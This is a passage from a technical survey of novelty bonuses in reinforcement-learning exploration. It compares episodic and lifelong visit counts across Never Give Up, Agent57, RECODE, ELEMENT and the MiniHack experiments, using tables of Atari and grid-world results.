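With the trained embedding, the agent learned to explore mazes it had never seen. It followed each branch as far as it could and then walked back, sometimes dozens of steps, to reach an unexplored one. The researchers also tested an agent whose embedding came from an untrained network with random weights, and another that used RND alone. Neither agent learned to explore this way or to avoid the walls, because the changing colours kept registering as novel.

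The maze suits an episodic memory in two ways. Its layout changes every episode, so the agent gains little from remembering which squares it visited in earlier ones. Within an episode, only the agent's position and the colours change, and the agent cannot influence the colours. The test shows that training on actions can remove this kind of distraction, but it does not cover randomness that the agent itself triggers.

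### Removing the lifelong factor

Another experiment in *Never Give Up* removed RND and left only the episodic bonus. The score fell from about 8,700 to 3,000 on *Montezuma's Revenge* but rose on *Pitfall!* from about 9,400 to 15,200.

The drop on *Montezuma's Revenge* fits the way the bonus works. The agent has to cross the early rooms in every game to reach a distant one. An episodic bonus alone is as large for wandering through those early rooms again as for reaching the distant room, while the lifelong factor can make the bonus for the distant room up to five times as large.

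The *Pitfall!* result is harder to interpret. One possible cause is the on-screen countdown clock. RND scores the whole image, so it can give a high novelty score to a clock reading the agent rarely survives to see, wherever the character is standing. The action-based embedding is unlikely to record the clock. Chance may also have contributed, because *Pitfall!* scores vary widely between runs. Badia and colleagues report 18,756 ± 9,784 for Agent57 and 15,195 ± 8,005 for a partly upgraded version of the earlier agent. A gap of 5,800 points is smaller than either spread. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Agent57's spread was 2,940, about half the drop there.

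The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that lifelong novelty helps in one hard game, but only weak evidence that it hurts in another. It also shows that an agent can score well above zero on *Pitfall!* with only an episodic memory, which starts empty in each episode.

### What Agent57 changed

The agent in *Never Give Up* trains 32 policies at once in a single network. The policies differ in how heavily they discount distant rewards and in the weight β on the bonus, which ranges from zero, for a policy trained only on the game's points, to 0.3, for the most exploratory. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of the 32 at random. The agent did well on the hardest exploration games but failed on some easy ones. On *Surround*, in which two snakes try to trap each other, it played no better than chance, while R2D2, the older agent it was built on, achieved the best possible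 score.

Badia and colleagues traced this failure to mixing two kinds of reward in one network. They demonstrated the problem with a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Taking the coin earns a point and ends the episode. A policy that maximizes points should walk straight to the coin, but one that maximizes novelty should avoid it and visit every other square. When they increased the weight of the novelty bonus, the single network failed to learn to walk straight to the coin. *Surround* has the same structure, because trapping the opponent earns a point but cuts exploration short.

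Agent57 uses one network to predict future points and another to predict future bonuses, and adds the two predictions:

value = value of points + β × value of bonuses

In theory, the sum leads to the same behaviour as a single network would, but separate networks can each adapt to the size and noise of their own reward. With this change alone, the score on *Surround* rose to 9.77 out of 10.

The researchers also replaced the random choice of policy with a bandit, an algorithm for choosing among options whose payoffs are uncertain. (The name comes from slot machines.) The bandit treats each of the 32 policies as an option. Half the time it picks one at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest value of

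average game score + √(1/n)

where n is the number of times it has used that policy recently. This is another count-based bonus, but its count is neither episodic nor lifelong, since it covers a sliding window of the last 160 episodes. The reason for the window is that the policies keep changing as the network learns. A policy's score from a million episodes ago says little about its score now, so a lifelong count would make the bandit too sure of itself. An episodic count would be useless because the bandit makes only one choice per episode. The window is a compromise for a quantity that drifts slowly.

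In some games, including *Gravitar* and *James Bond*, the bandit favoured exploratory policies at first and later moved to ones that seek points. In *Skiing*, it soon settled on policies that value distant rewards, which makes sense because the game gives its only reward at the end of the run. The bandit learns from game scores alone how much exploration helps, without measuring what the agent knows.

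### All 57 games, and the three that needed novelty

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. *Never Give Up* and MuZero, an agent that plans ahead, had each beaten it on 51 games, and R2D2 had beaten it on 52. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but took 78 billion to pass it on the last game, *Skiing*.

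A comparison in the same paper shows how much of this depended on the novelty bonus. The researchers gave R2D2 a bandit that chooses how much to value distant rewards, but no bonus. It beat the human benchmark on 54 games, and the scores show which three were missing:

| Game | Human benchmark | R2D2 with a bandit, no novelty bonus | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 3,000 | 9,352 |
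| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 40,700 | 79,716 |

Rewards are very hard to find in all three games. On 44 of the other 54 games, the agent without the bonus scored higher than Agent57, though often by a small margin. The novelty bonus was essential in a few games but slightly lowered scores in most, even though Agent57 used a bandit that could turn it down.

In the experiment without RND, the agent with a purely episodic bonus scored about 3,000 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same as R2D2 later scored in the table with no bonus. On *Pitfall!*, it scored 15,200, while R2D2 scored zero. The comparison is rough because the agents differ in other respects, including how long they trained. But it suggests that the episodic memory mattered most in *Pitfall!* and the lifelong factor in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

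*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of how agents play games, notes that the modest human benchmark reflects a person with two hours of play. When scores are measured against human world records instead, the study puts Agent57's median at 43.62%, where 100% would match the record.

### The same bonus with far less data

Kapturowski and colleagues built an agent, MEME, to reach the same result with less play. It beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, a 200th of what Agent57 needed. The reduction averaged 63-fold across games, ranging from 9-fold on *Road Runner* to 721-fold on *Skiing*.

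Almost all of this improvement came from changes to how the agent learns, rather than from a better measure of novelty. MEME still empties its memory at each reset, sums the similarities of the nearest neighbours and multiplies the result by a clipped RND factor. But Agent57 used each episode to train only the policy that had played it, while MEME trains all its policies, now 16, on every episode. MEME also spreads information about a rare reward through the network's predictions faster, limits how much those predictions can change at once, and uses a deeper network. Agent57 therefore needed much of its data because it learned slowly from what it had already found.

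MEME also partly reversed the separation of the two networks. Points and bonuses share most of one network and have separate outputs only at the end. A single output for their sum worked about as well in a further test. With the other changes stabilising learning, the separation that had been crucial for *Surround* was no longer important.

One weakness of the embedding appeared when the researchers turned on sticky actions, which make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. MEME still beat the benchmark on every game after 505 million frames, but its mean score fell from 4,087% to 3,463% of the human level. Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the drop to the embedding. It learns by predicting the agent's action from two screens, so a novelty measure built on it depends on an accurate record of what the agent did. With sticky actions,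 the recorded action is sometimes wrong because the game carried out a different one.

Their result is hard to reconcile with *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes *Pitfall!* with sticky actions as "largely unsolved without human demonstrations or domain knowledge". That paper's method turns off the game's timer during its exploration phase so that the agent can explore without resets, then restores it for evaluation. Hard exploration on Atari is still an active subject, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) evaluates its agent on the ten difficult games that Badia and colleagues selected to compare versions of Agent57.

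### Overpaying for randomness while the memory is sparse

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, criticise episodic bonuses that depend on similarity to stored states. Under such a bonus, random variation counts as familiar only after the memory has collected enough varied examples. Until then, they argue, the bonus is too large for random or uninformative states, and the agent wastes its early experience on them.

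Under the formula in *Never Give Up*, a screen at the typical distance from everything in memory earns 90.6 when the memory holds one embedding and 30.5 when it holds ten or more, though the screen is no more informative in the first case. Hou and colleagues are concerned with early exploration, but the program empties this memory at every reset, so it is sparse again at the start of each episode, even after years of training. How much this matters depends on the embedding. If it maps all the random screens to nearly the same vector, the second one counts as a near-duplicate and earns about 1.

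Their experiments test other methods with similar designs. In one, an image of the digit 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. EDT, a method that rewards distance from the nearest state in an episodic memory, gave larger rewards for the random digits throughout the test. Another experiment, with a car in a valley, added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. EDT's coverage of the possible positions and speeds fell from 82% to 54%.

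The most relevant result for *Never Give Up* comes from IDF, a method that rewards prediction error rather than distance from a memory but uses the same kind of embedding, trained to identify the agent's action. In the car experiment, IDF's coverage fell from 91% to 13%, the largest drop of the seven methods. Such an embedding can leave out the flickering walls of the Disco Maze, because the agent has no influence over them. But random readings that appear only after a particular action reveal which action the agent took, so training can preserve some trace of them.

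Hou and colleagues propose rewarding learning progress instead. Their agent predicts its next observation, and a second network estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is the estimated old error minus the current one. Once the agent has learned all it can about a random digit, it gets no bonus for seeing more examples, because they do not improve its predictions. In the digit experiment, the bonus fell to zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 steps. In the car experiment, adding the random action reduced coverage only from 76% to 67%. This was the highest coverage of any method with the random action available, although several methods did better without it. The bonus measures whether experience has improved the agent's predictions, while using a visit count means assuming that it has.

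They also built their own version of *Never Give Up*, since no official code exists, and it earned no points on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 50 million steps. This is weak evidence against the method because 50 million steps is only 200 million frames, even at four frames per step, and Agent57 needed more than 5 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on that game.

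## RECODE: a similar memory kept through all of training

The memory in *Never Give Up* gives an episodic count only because the program empties it at every reset. The embedding and the similarity formula would work equally well on a memory that was never emptied, but storing an embedding for every step of training would take far too much space. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-Term Novelty-Based Exploration*, save space by merging similar observations. Their method, RECODE, keeps one memory of fixed size through all of training and uses it in place of both the episodic memory and RND.

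### Cluster centres with counters

The memory holds a fixed number of cluster centres, 50,000 in the Atari experiments. Each centre is a point in embedding space with a counter attached. For every new embedding, the program takes these steps:

1. It finds all centres within a distance d of the new embedding, where d comes from a running average of distances to the nearest 20 centres. It then adds up (1 + c) × K over these centres, where c is a centre's counter and K is its similarity to the new embedding, from a kernel much like the one in *Never Give Up*. The sum is the soft count.
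2. It sets the bonus to 1 / (√soft count + 0.01), then divides by a running estimate of the bonus's standard deviation.
3. It multiplies every counter in the memory by a decay constant slightly below 1.
4. It finds the nearest centre. If the squared distance is below 0.2d², it merges the embedding into that centre, which means adding 1 to the counter and moving the centre 1/(c + 1) of the way towards the embedding.
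5. If the nearest centre is farther away, the embedding has a 5% chance of becoming a new centre with a counter of 1. Otherwise the program merges it into the nearest centre anyway.
6. A new centre has to replace an old one. The program picks the old one at random, with odds proportional to 1/c², and adds its counter to that of its nearest neighbour.

The soft count includes all centres within distance d, rather than only the nearest ten. With only the nearest ten, a new centre could push one with a large counter off the list, so that visiting a place made it look newer. The change also removes the cap of 10 on the pseudo-count in *Never Give Up*.

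The 5% chance keeps most one-off glitches out of the memory, since a distant embedding has to turn up about 20 times on average before it gets a centre. Until then, RECODE adds its visits to the count of the nearest existing centre, which may be quite different. When RECODE deletes a centre, it adds that centre's count to a neighbour's, so the neighbour's count also includes visits made elsewhere.

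Many copies of the agent, called actors, play separate games at the same time. In *Never Give Up*, each actor has its own memory, but in RECODE they all share one. A corridor that other actors have crossed therefore counts as familiar to an actor that has never been there. This is reasonable for facts that hold in every game, because all the actors use the same network, which learns from all their experience. But it is wrong for anything that varies between games, such as whether the corridor's floor is wet, because an actor can't learn that about its own game from crossings in other games.

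### Why a lasting memory has to fade

The network that produces the embeddings keeps training while the agent explores, so the same screen gets a different vector later on. This representation drift hardly affects a memory that lasts one episode. In a lasting memory, however, a centre can build up a high counter and then end up in a part of the embedding space that no screen maps to any more. Without decay, its high counter would keep it in memory indefinitely. Decay lowers the counter until the program is likely to replace the centre.

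*Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning* (2019) measured drift in an image-matching network by comparing the features of the same image at different points in training. The features changed little over short intervals, and extremely slowly once the learning rate fell. But RECODE's memory can reach back millions of steps, and even slow drift may add up over that span.

Two experiments by Saade and colleagues indicate that RECODE needs decay mainly because its embeddings drift. When they switched decay off, scores fell significantly, especially on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*. They then trained a new agent from scratch using a frozen embedding network, taken from an agent after 400 million frames. The new agent did about as well without decay as with it. Its policy still changed during training, so changes in behaviour alone do not seem to make decay necessary.

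RND works poorly when the embeddings drift. Saade and colleagues tried it on the action-based embeddings instead of raw images, and the agent failed on both games. They suggest that RND cannot distinguish a large copying error caused by a new place from one caused by a changed embedding of an old place.

Another remedy is to recompute the old entries. Lillo and Cheney do this with their archive of policies after each update of the embedding network, using stored recordings of the policies' behaviour. RECODE cannot recompute its centres because it discards each observation after merging it.

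### Where a fading counter settles

Suppose that the agent visits a place once every T steps and that each step multiplies its counter by g. If the counter is C just after a visit, it has shrunk to g^T × C by the next one, which then adds 1. The counter stops growing when the gain equals the loss:

C = g^T × C + 1, so C = 1 / (1 − g^T)

For example, with g = 0.9999 and T = 1,000, the counter levels off at about 10.5. It comes within 1% of that value after about 47 visits, so it is almost the same after 50 visits as after 10,000. The table compares this decay rate with the two that Saade and colleagues used, 0.999 for Atari and 0.997 for a set of 3D tasks called DM-HARD-8.

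| Steps between visits | g = 0.9999 (illustrative) | g = 0.999 (Atari) | g = 0.997 (DM-HARD-8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The counter measures how often the agent has visited a place recently. As with the corridor in the building example, 10,000 visits to a place that never changes should reduce the margin of error to 0.0136. Using the counter's value of 10.5 in the formula instead gives 0.42, about thirty times as wide.

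If the visits stop, the counter halves every 6,931 steps at g = 0.9999 and every 693 steps at g = 0.999. An Atari episode can last 27,000 steps, so with the paper's setting a counter can fall almost to zero within a single episode. The memory can still be long, because the counters are only part of the soft count.

If the decay runs at every update, as in the published algorithm, each update multiplies the sum of all the counters by g and then adds 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − g). For Atari that limit is 1,000, or an average of at most 0.02 for each of the 50,000 centres, so most counters must be close to zero. The soft count then comes mainly from the 1 in (1 + c) and depends mostly on how many centres lie nearby, so RECODE's long-term memory is mostly in the positions of its centres.

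A neglected place therefore becomes "unknown" again in two stages. If a centre matches the place exactly, has a counter of 9.5 and has no other centres within d, the soft count is 10.5 and the bonus, before rescaling, is 0.31. Once the counter has faded, the soft count is 1 and the bonus is 0.99. If the program then deletes the centre, the soft count drops to zero and the bonus rises to 100, the same as for a place the agent has never seen.

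A centre can stay in memory for a long time before it is deleted. For an agent that had learned to reach the end of *Pitfall!*, most centres were much older than one episode, and the oldest dated back thousands of episodes. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most common age was about 2 million steps, or hundreds of episodes, and many centres were ten times older. These ages are counted from when each centre was created, but every merge moves the centre towards a new embedding. A centre with a counter of 0.02 moves 98% of the way, so an old centre may hold a recent view. This helps the memory keep up with drift, but the stored information doesn't go back as far as the ages suggest.

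### When fading is a false alarm

A place the agent has stopped visiting should gradually count as unknown again if the agent has lost knowledge of it, either because the network has forgotten what it learned there or because the place has changed.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, work out what fading costs when the world changes. In their bandit problem, the slot machines' average payouts change abruptly at unknown times. The gambler chooses much as Agent57's bandit does, by average payout plus a count-based bonus, but with a decaying count in place of the sliding window. Over n plays with u changes, the number of times the gambler plays an inferior machine is at most, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor,

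n(1 − g) + u/(1 − g)

The first term is the loss from forgetting, which makes the gambler keep rechecking machines that have not changed. The second is the loss from relying on outdated results after each change. Their sum is smallest when 1 − g = √(u/n), so the best memory span, 1/(1 − g), grows with the square root of the time between changes. If nothing changes, the best choice is g = 1, which means no fading. Any lower fixed value makes the first term grow in proportion to the number of plays.

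By this reasoning, an agent in the unchanging building should not let its counts fade unless its network is forgetting. RECODE fades them anyway because of its embeddings. A robot that used the soft count to decide when to call for help might call from a corridor it knew well, just because it had been working in another wing.

The counts also decay only when the memory receives an observation, so a robot that is switched off for a month keeps the same counts, even if builders move the walls in the meantime.

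Engineers met the same difficulty in recursive least squares, a method for estimating unknown quantities from a stream of measurements. In *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) explain that the method stores a measure of accumulated information. At each step, it multiplies this measure by a forgetting factor and adds the latest measurement's contribution. For a single quantity with equally weighted measurements, this is a decaying counter. In one of their examples, the input varies for 2,500 steps and then stays constant. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, part of the stored information then decays to zero. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) addresses the same problem, known as estimator windup.

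Goel and colleagues recommend forgetting old information only where new information is arriving. For visit counts, that would mean lowering a place's counter only when the agent observes the place again. The robot would no longer call from the familiar corridor, but it would remain confident about a corridor that someone had rebuilt while it was away. The rule would not suit RECODE either, because decay is meant to remove obsolete centres, and those receive no new observations.

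Tracking familiarity and ability separately may help. *ANCORA* (2026), a self-play method for training models to reason, multiplies its visit counts by a factor such as 0.995 at every step. It uses a separate factor, 0.996 by default, for its estimate of how well the model can solve each problem, so designers can tune the two factors independently.

### Results against Never Give Up and RND

Saade and colleagues tested RECODE on eight hard Atari games, with six runs per game. They used the MEME agent throughout and changed only the bonus. On *Pitfall!*, RECODE averaged 77,737 points against 44,948 for the bonus from *Never Give Up*, and it was the first agent to reach the game's end screen. The two scored nearly the same when averaged over all of training, so RECODE's lead came late. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RECODE scored 11,592 and the *Never Give Up* bonus scored 10,715, but the difference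 was well within the variation between runs. RECODE did worse on *Hero* and much better on *Q\*bert*, where a bug allows very high scores.

The episodic memory alone could not solve *Montezuma's Revenge*, and RND alone could not solve *Pitfall!*. RECODE handled both with a single count. In another test, the researchers attached a panel of random noise to the screen in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The noise badly hurt the bonus from *Never Give Up*, whose RND factor scores the whole image, but had little effect on RECODE's average score.

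In the DM-HARD-8 tasks, an agent must find and use objects in a 3D world to reach an apple. Object shapes, colours and positions change every episode, but the layouts stay essentially the same. Saade and colleagues developed a new embedding, CASM, for these tasks. It predicts the agent's actions from a longer sequence of observations and actions, some of them hidden, so that it can capture information that two consecutive images don't show. The table gives average scores over three runs.

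| Task | Human | *Never Give Up*, with CASM | RECODE, older embedding | RECODE, with CASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 7.90 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Drawbridge | 12.30 | 4.15 | 12.41 | 12.86 |
| Navigate Cubes | 7.80 | 9.76 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Push Blocks | 8.40 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 4.06 |
| Remember Sensor | 7.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw Across | 5.70 | 0 | 0 | 9.72 |
| Wall Sensor | 9.10 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
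| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Saade and colleagues report beating the human score on six tasks, including Push Blocks, but the average scores support this for only five. RECODE still beat *Never Give Up* on every task where either scored at all, when both used the same embedding.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reset, because RECODE also drops RND, shares its memory between actors and counts differently. The researchers did not test a version that empties its memory every episode. Their closest test was a simulation in which the data gradually spread over a growing area. With strong decay, RECODE's centres matched only the recent data. As the researchers weakened the decay, the centres came to reflect the whole history. The same memory can therefore produce a short-term or a long-term count, depending on the decay rate.

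### Searching everything the agent has seen

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) avoid drift in *ELEMENT* by using a fixed embedding network, arguing that if the network changed, an agent could reach seemingly new states without doing anything meaningful. Their lifelong bonus is log(ρ + 1), where ρ is the distance from the current state to the third-nearest state in a memory that covers all of training. Nothing in the memory fades, so familiar states stay familiar.

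Comparing each state with millions of others would be too slow, so the program links every stored state to its nearest neighbours. A search starts from up to 20 random states and moves from each to whichever linked neighbour is closest to the current state, for at most 20 moves. *SUN* (2026) instead stores a neighbour count beside each entry in the agent's record of past experience and raises the counts of nearby entries whenever it adds a new one, so finding the novelty of a stored state takes a single lookup.

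ELEMENT's memory spans all of training but does not include every visit. In the simulated-robot tasks, the program adds states to it only during the first 50,000 of every 500,000 steps. Li and colleagues chose this so that the lifelong bonus discourages return visits only slowly. For a robot deciding when to ask for help, this would be a serious flaw, because a place could look equally new for 450,000 steps however often the robot went there.

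ELEMENT also has an episodic bonus, which rewards states from episodes in which the agent saw a wide variety of states. With this bonus alone, a simulated four-legged robot kept heading in one direction. With the lifelong bonus alone, it avoided directions it had already tried but never went far in any direction. With both, it explored outwards in all directions. The combination covered more ground than four other methods in all five test environments. Li and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' reliance on lifelong novelty alone, but that cannot be the full explanation, because one of those methods, *Never Give Up*, also uses episodic novelty.

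### A coverage record that survives the restart

Software makes it possible to keep a lasting record without embeddings. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) train an agent called JAMEL to explore web applications. An action counts as novel if it makes the application run code that has not run before in the session. A session contains several episodes, and the browser returns to the start page after each one, but the program keeps the record. Tian and colleagues say that a visited state "must never register as novel again", or the agent could collect rewards by cycling through the same few pages. The record is lifelong within one application's session but does not carry over to other applications.

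When Stanton and Clune never cleared their grid, its one-time rewards may have vanished too quickly for the agent to learn from them. JAMEL avoids this problem. A general-purpose language model first explores the applications, and the program keeps each episode up to the last step that ran new code. JAMEL then learns to imitate those 24,000 steps, so it can still learn from a discovery after the reward is gone.

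On ten unfamiliar applications, JAMEL ran new code in an average of 20.7 of its 50 steps. Two other open models averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given its full history, averaged 19.9 with text alone and 20.9 with screenshots, but it processed at least 17 times as much input. JAMEL compresses each past step into a single vector and keeps them all. Tian and colleagues did not test a version whose coverage record restarts with each episode, so these scores do not show how much the lasting record contributed.

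Such a record would be a poor trigger for asking for help, like the high visit count at the safe that would not open. A single run of the checkout code marks that code as familiar for the rest of the session, even if the payment failed.

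## MiniHack maps: when each episode is a different world

RECODE's lasting memory suits a world that keeps its layout from one episode to the next. The case for an episodic count is strongest when every episode puts the agent on a map it has never seen, because finding a corner empty on one map gives the agent no information about the same corner on the next.

Tasks whose map changes every episode are contextual Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. It specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In a contextual MDP, each episode starts by randomly drawing a context c, such as a map, and then a starting state that can depend on c. The context stays fixed until the reset, and the probability of each next state also depends on it. The agent's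 goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average over all contexts. An Atari game is the special case with only one context.

### From one map to endless maps

Henaff and colleagues compared the two counts on MiniHack, a collection of small tasks built on the dungeon game *NetHack*. In the MultiRoom task, the agent has to cross six connected rooms to reach a goal, and it is rewarded only for reaching that goal. The walls are lava, and touching one ends the episode. Random wandering almost never reaches the goal, so agents without a bonus score close to zero.

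The agents received either the lifelong bonus 1/√N or the first-visit episodic bonus, both based on counts of the agent's x and y coordinates. The researchers then varied how many maps the task could draw from. The table gives the average reward over five runs and the spread between them.

| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
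| 5 | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Endless | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |

The lifelong bonus works almost perfectly on a single map but fails with an endless supply of maps, while the episodic bonus shows no clear trend. Two variants of the task showed the same pattern. With locked doors that the agent must kick down, the lifelong bonus fell from 0.72 on one map to −0.23 on endless maps, and with roaming monsters it fell from 0.99 to zero. The episodic bonus changed by no more than about 0.02 in either variant.

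The lifelong count fails because it pools visits to the same coordinates on different maps. If the agent has visited a square 10,000 times in training, the bonus for another visit is only 0.01, even if the goal is on that square in the current map.

Strictly speaking, the problem is how states are described for counting. If the description included the whole map and every episode had a new map, no state would recur in a later episode, so the lifelong count would always equal the episodic one. The two counts can differ only when the description treats states from different episodes as the same. The hallway with and without the key raised the same problem.

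### Counting messages instead of positions

MiniHack also prints text messages, such as "The door opens!" and "It's a wall". When Henaff and colleagues counted these messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus's score on endless MultiRoom maps rose from zero to 0.99. The maps were just as varied, but a message about an opening door means progress on all of them, so experience from one map is useful on the next.

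The episodic bonus did worse with messages, at 0.59 ± 0.49. That average and spread would fit three runs that solved the task and two that earned no reward. One likely reason is that a first-visit bonus rewards a useless message as much as an opening door, and does so again in every episode. The lifelong bonus shrinks for messages that are easy to trigger, so rarer messages bring a larger bonus.

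In KeyRoom, another task with endless maps, the agent has to find a key and open the door to a small room that contains the exit. When counting messages, the lifelong bonus scored 0.97 and the episodic bonus 0.89. Neither solved the task when counting positions.

The episodic bonus can also fail when it counts positions. Suppose a fixed map has M corridors, each of which takes a whole episode to walk, and only one ends in a reward. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus when walked to its end, so an agent that has settled on one has no reason to try another, and its chance of having picked the right one is 1 in M. A lifelong bonus shrinks in the corridor the agent keeps walking, which pushes the agent towards the others. In Corridors, a MiniHack task with a single map and several dead ends, the lifelong bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10 ± 0.68.

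### How much a feature's value varies between maps

Henaff and colleagues explain these results with a single criterion. They use ψ for the function that turns a state into the feature being counted, such as a position or a message. The value V\*(s) of a state s is the total reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect from there. In context c, the value of a feature z is the lowest value among the reachable states that have this feature:

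V_c(z) = min V\*(s), over reachable states s with ψ(s) = z

A feature's value is the lowest value among the states that have it, so if a feature has a high value, every state with that feature does too. For positions in MultiRoom, the researchers compute the value as 0.9^k, where k is the number of steps to the goal. A square next to the goal has a value of 0.9, and one 20 steps away has 0.12. A new map moves the goal, which changes the values of the squares, but the message "The door opens!" has a high value on every map.

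If the values vary little between contexts, a lifelong bonus will eventually lead the agent to features that are valuable everywhere. If they vary a lot, the bonus may already have run out for a feature that is valuable in the current episode. An episodic bonus encourages the agent to cover all the features in every episode, so it finds the valuable ones if the episode is long enough.

The researchers measure this variation by drawing two contexts at random and computing the cosine similarity between their lists of feature values. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. It averaged 0.198 for positions on endless MultiRoom maps, 0.951 for messages on the same maps and 0.991 for messages in KeyRoom.

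For positions on 3, 5 and 10 maps, the similarity was 0.465, 0.358 and 0.278, falling along with the lifelong bonus's score. This series supports the criterion less than it appears to, because the similarity varies only with the number of maps. With three maps, a third of the random pairs are the same map twice, with a similarity of 1. If the other pairs have a similarity of 0.198, the average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.198 = 0.465, the reported figure. The same calculation reproduces the other two figures. The switch from positions to messages is better evidence, because the similarity and the score both rose while the number of maps stayed the same.

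An agent could not use the criterion to decide which count to trust, because computing it requires the optimal values, which the agent is still trying to learn. The criterion also averages over all features. If one corridor of a building were rearranged every night and everything else stayed the same, the similarity would be close to 1, but the agent's past visits to that corridor would still be a poor guide to it.

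### Methods that fail without their episodic count

Several exploration methods already included an episodic count before this study, with little explanation of why it helped. In NovelD, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

max( novelty(s′) − α × novelty(s), 0 ), paid only on the first visit to s′ in the episode

The novelty is the lifelong RND error, and α is a constant. The bonus is large when the agent steps from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) added the first-visit rule in *NovelD* because an agent could otherwise step back and forth between the two states and collect the bonus each time. They did not intend the rule to measure what the agent knew about the current episode's map.

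MiniGrid is a set of grid-world tasks that generate a new layout for each episode. NovelD solved all the static tasks within 120 million steps, while the earlier methods tested got no reward on about half of them. NovelD performed worse without the first-visit rule. Adding the rule to plain RND improved its performance, but RND still performed much worse than NovelD.

In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the episodic count from NovelD, RIDE and AGAC. RIDE rewards actions that change the embedding of the agent's surroundings, and AGAC rewards the agent for acting differently from a network trained to imitate it. Without the counts, all three methods failed to learn on MiniGrid.

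*Revisiting Intrinsic Reward for Exploration in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separated the two kinds of reward more systematically by comparing all combinations of several lifelong and episodic rewards on MiniGrid. According to Lillo and Cheney, who cite the study as a reason for choosing an episodic bonus, the lifelong rewards included RND, RIDE and BeBold (an early version of NovelD), and the episodic ones were a count and a record of visited states. Episodic rewards alone matched or beat the best earlier methods, while lifelong rewards alone made hardly any progress.

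Wang and colleagues conclude that the episodic reward matters more than the lifelong one. They attribute the weak results of the lifelong rewards to inaccurate measurement of how novel a state was. Poor measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because the lifelong position counts in MultiRoom were exact and agents using them still scored zero on endless maps. Their conclusion also comes from a benchmark in which the layout changes every episode. In Corridors, where the layout never changes, the lifelong count worked much better than the episodic one.

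*Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) describes another way lifelong novelty can fail on generated maps. Everything on a new map looks new, so the agent gets stuck around the first unfamiliar states it meets. The paper's remedy also combines the two kinds of novelty, multiplying a lifelong count-based reward by the number of new states each step adds to an episodic record.

### An episodic count for states that never repeat

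Exact counts fail on full MiniHack observations, as they do on raw images, because each observation includes a time-step counter, so it occurs only once per episode. NovelD's first-visit rule then never blocks a bonus, and standard NovelD performed poorly. Counting only positions worked very well on navigation tasks but failed on all the tasks that required a skill, such as using a magic wand. Counting only messages worked well on the skill tasks but poorly on navigation.

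In their 2022 paper, Henaff and colleagues propose E3B, which works on embeddings and does not need a designer to choose what to count. It learns its embedding φ by predicting the agent's actions, as *Never Give Up* does. The bonus is

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, where C = (sum of φφᵀ over earlier states in the episode) + λI

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, 0.1 in the MiniHack experiments. At each reset, C returns to λI.

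The resemblance to a count is clearest when each state has its own coordinate, with an embedding that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. C is then diagonal, with entries Ne + λ, so the bonus is 1/(Ne + λ). With λ = 0.1, the bonus is 10 on the first visit to a state, 0.91 on the second and 0.11 on the tenth.

Learned embeddings can also lie between these extremes. Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional and the agent has spent 100 steps of an episode at (1, 0). The bonus is then 0.01 for another step there, 10 for a state at (0, 1), and 6.4 for a state at (0.6, 0.8). The bonus is larger the further a state's embedding points in directions the agent has not yet covered in that episode.

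E3B outperformed the other methods overall on 16 MiniHack tasks. A version that computed C from all of training instead of the current episode did significantly worse. This test isolates the effect of resetting C each episode better than the comparisons for *Never Give Up* and RECODE, because the bonus formula and how the embedding was learned stayed the same, but it covers only tasks whose maps change between episodes.

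### Photorealistic houses and an unchanging game

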